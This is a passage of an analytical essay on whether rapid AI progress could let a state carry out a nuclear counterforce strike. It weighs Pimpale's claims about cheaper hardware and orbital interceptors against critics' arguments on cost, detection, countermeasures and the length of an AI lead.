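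Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to about 96% if the misses were independent. The 44 interceptors could then engage 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping them all. Four surviving Russian Yars launchers could fire about 12 warheads.

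President Donald Trump's Golden Dome programme, announced in January 2025, is meant to be much larger and to include interceptors in orbit. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimates a cost of up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

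Even a perfect missile defense would not stop an underwater drone such as Russia's Poseidon, or nuclear weapons that a desperate country had already smuggled into its enemy's territory.

### No rehearsal, and a doubtful president

An attacker would also have to trust its own system. It could test parts of the system separately, but it could not practise on the rival's actual submarines, launchers and command networks all at once without seeming to start a war.

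Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might well doubt this, and would have to trust it more than any previous claim by an intelligence agency before launching hundreds of nuclear weapons. The attacker would also have to be sure that it had seen through every deception, and Geist's work suggests that it could not be sure.

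Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. Officials worried about public opinion, starting another war and looking like the aggressor. This is one case, and the United States had few bombs at the time, so the example gives limited reassurance about a future leader who expected a rival to gain the same capability soon.

The argument from doubt is also weaker if a leader will accept an imperfect result. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, or aiming at an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do. On that view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy notes that no technical study can determine how much damage a government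 would accept. A government already under attack, or convinced that it soon would be, might accept a great deal of damage.

### If AI advances very quickly

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a very fast advance could change their conclusion. Some AI researchers expect that AI will begin to improve itself and go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. If that advance produces military advantages faster than other countries can adapt, those countries' forces will be exposed for a time, as the Soviet Union's submarines were in the Cold War.

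If a country filled the ocean with sensors or put thousands of interceptors in orbit, its rivals would notice and have years to respond. But if AI suddenly became much better at analysing data that the country already collected, its rivals might see nothing change. This is a serious weakness in the argument from countermeasures, which assumes that the defender knows it needs them. Precautions that crews take routinely would still help, because they do not depend on a warning.

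Winter-Levy expects armed forces to lag behind the technology even then, because they would still have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and persuade political leaders to act. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay published on Substack, is less optimistic. It argues that nuclear weapons only give a country time to build better protection, and that a country without comparable AI could not build it fast enough.

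### Pimpale's argument about production

Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, and previously worked testing AI systems. The June 2026 article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* summarises a longer study Pimpale had already published. The argument focuses more on cheap hardware than on software for finding launchers. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

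A successful disarming strike would have to meet six conditions at once.

| Condition | What Pimpale expects to make it easier |
|---|---|
| Stop the rival from launching on warning | Mostly weapons that already exist |
| Find and destroy its submarines | Large satellite constellations and underwater drones |
| Find and destroy its mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy its silos | More accurate missiles |
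| Intercept the missiles that survive | Cheap interceptors, about 100,000 of them in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons | Smaller, more accurate warheads, which might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

Pimpale argues, partly rightly, that cost rather than physics has kept these conditions out of reach. By Stefanick's figures, scanning 10 million square kilometres of ocean with lasers every hour would take at least 35,000 satellites. Cheaper manufacturing could make that affordable, but the lasers still could not penetrate cloud or reach a deep submarine.

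The longer study judges a surprise attack in peacetime to be the most feasible option, because most mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and only a few submarines would be at sea. It considers only the United States and China capable of attempting one. It also calls missile defence essential to such an attack, since even a well-executed strike would probably miss some weapons.

### Would costs fall tenfold?

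Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. Production takes the remaining 31 to 51%. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the research and office work.

If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still pay for production, so their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by 68 to 80% as well.

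Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that production costs include engineers' salaries and components whose prices reflect their own research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings on such costs could take the total well past threefold. But technicians, materials and launches would still cost money, and the accounts do not show how much of the production cost AI could remove.

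Both companies also make small numbers of complicated machines, so research is a large part of their costs. If an interceptor costs $10 billion to develop, development adds $10 million to the price of each when the government buys 1,000, but only $100,000 when it buys 100,000. For a constellation as large as the one Pimpale describes, the saving on research would therefore matter less and the cost of manufacturing more.

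The article illustrates the stakes with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses an arms race. Pimpale then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. But the article forecasts only a tenfold saving, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

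### How many interceptors a shield would need

A defense based in orbit needs many more interceptors than there are missiles to hit, because most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many it would take to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they begin to release warheads and decoys.

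The number depends mainly on how long the engines burn, because the interceptor can travel only for that long, minus the time the system takes to notice the launch and react. A simplified version of their calculation assumes a 45-second reaction time and an interceptor that flies at 6 kilometres a second, and ignores orbital details.

| Missile | Engines burn for | Distance an interceptor can cover | Interceptors in orbit for each one within reach |
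|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, an old Russian liquid-fuelled missile | 245 seconds | 1,200 km | 113 |
| Topol, a Russian truck-mounted missile | 186 seconds | 846 km | 227 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 330 km | 1,490 |

By this arithmetic, about 440 of Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could reach a group of Topols fired from one place, but only 67 could reach fast-burning missiles. If 20 fast-burning missiles survived a first strike, there would still be three interceptors for each. A shield of that size might therefore stop a small surviving force, provided the interceptors worked and the rival had not damaged the constellation first. Lair and colleagues think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

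The cost is harder to judge. Lair and colleagues estimate that several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars up front, which suggests very roughly $10 million each. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $1 trillion. A tenfold saving would cut this to $100 billion, but a saving limited to research and office work would cut it only to between $310 billion and $510 billion. The satellites also fall out of orbit. If they lasted five years, the government would have to replace a fifth of them every year.

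Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, gives Pimpale some support here, because the interceptors are the part that AI might make cheaper. A superpower might well be able to afford the first constellation, but keeping up with a rival's response would be harder.

Suppose the rival adds missiles, and a first strike destroys 19 out of every 20. The rival must buy 20 more for one to survive, which costs $20 million at Pimpale's illustrative price. If the survivor is a Topol fired alongside the others, the leader needs 227 more interceptors to have one more within reach of it. Even at a tenfold discount, those cost $227 million. The two sides would spend the same amount only if each missile cost about $11 million, so the result depends as much on the missile's price as on the interceptor's. Missiles fired from widely separated places would be cheaper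 to counter, because different interceptors would be within reach of each.

### Would the lead last long enough?

Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build all this once it had a sufficient lead in AI. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and considers it very uncertain which country will end up ahead.

A short lead gives only a small cost advantage if progress is steady. Suppose AI cuts the cost of military hardware tenfold over ten years, at a constant rate. A rival seven months behind would pay only about 14% more than the leader at any given time. If costs fell tenfold over two years instead, the rival would pay about twice as much as the leader. The leader would have the full tenfold advantage only if the tenfold drop happened within those seven months.

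Pimpale's example, in which the leader's interceptors become cheap and the rival's missiles do not, therefore requires either a very sudden advance or a lead of many years. The study suggests that a lead could grow, because better AI would help develop its successors, and predicts that Russia will depend on freely available models several years behind the best. If Russia were three years behind in the ten-year case, it would pay about twice as much as the leader, so the argument is stronger against Russia than against China.

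AI itself may advance faster than the study assumes. Pimpale expects AI to progress from tasks of about an hour in 2026 to tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have done even better. At that pace, AI would go from one-hour tasks to tasks lasting three eight-hour days in less than two years.

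The study acknowledges that factories and test ranges will be harder to speed up than design work. If design takes five years of a ten-year project and AI does it ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half years. Engineers still have to launch the satellites, see what fails and try again.

Construction would also reveal the plan. A surprise attack depends on catching the rival's launchers in their garrisons, but a rival that watched 100,000 interceptors go into orbit would have years to send its launchers out and keep more submarines at sea. Pimpale suggests that the leader could disguise some of the hardware, or announce its advantage and hope the rival gives in. The disguise would fail if a spy discovered it, and an announcement would give the rival time to prepare. Pimpale replies that the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next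 one. That may be true of sensors and software, but the rival could also build a tunnel or a few hundred decoys quickly.

### What a threatened country might do

Pimpale gives the weaker country three options. It could build more weapons and keep them on higher alert, try to slow the leading country's AI development, or negotiate limits on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign a treaty that benefited only its rival, although it might do so to make the rival less likely to fire early.

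Slowing the leader's AI would work only if the weaker country acted before the leader had trained the systems it needed. Lonergan describes a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which countries deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. Countries would find it hard to judge when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. They could start the war they feared if they acted on suspicion, or might be too late if they waited for proof.

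Goldstein and Salib consider more extreme responses. A country that feared AI-guided assassinations might let more officers order a launch. It might build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It could also threaten to detonate a large hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm its enemy too. Missile defences could not stop this, because the weapons would not have to leave the ground. An enemy might not believe such a suicidal threat, but the stockpile could still go off by accident.
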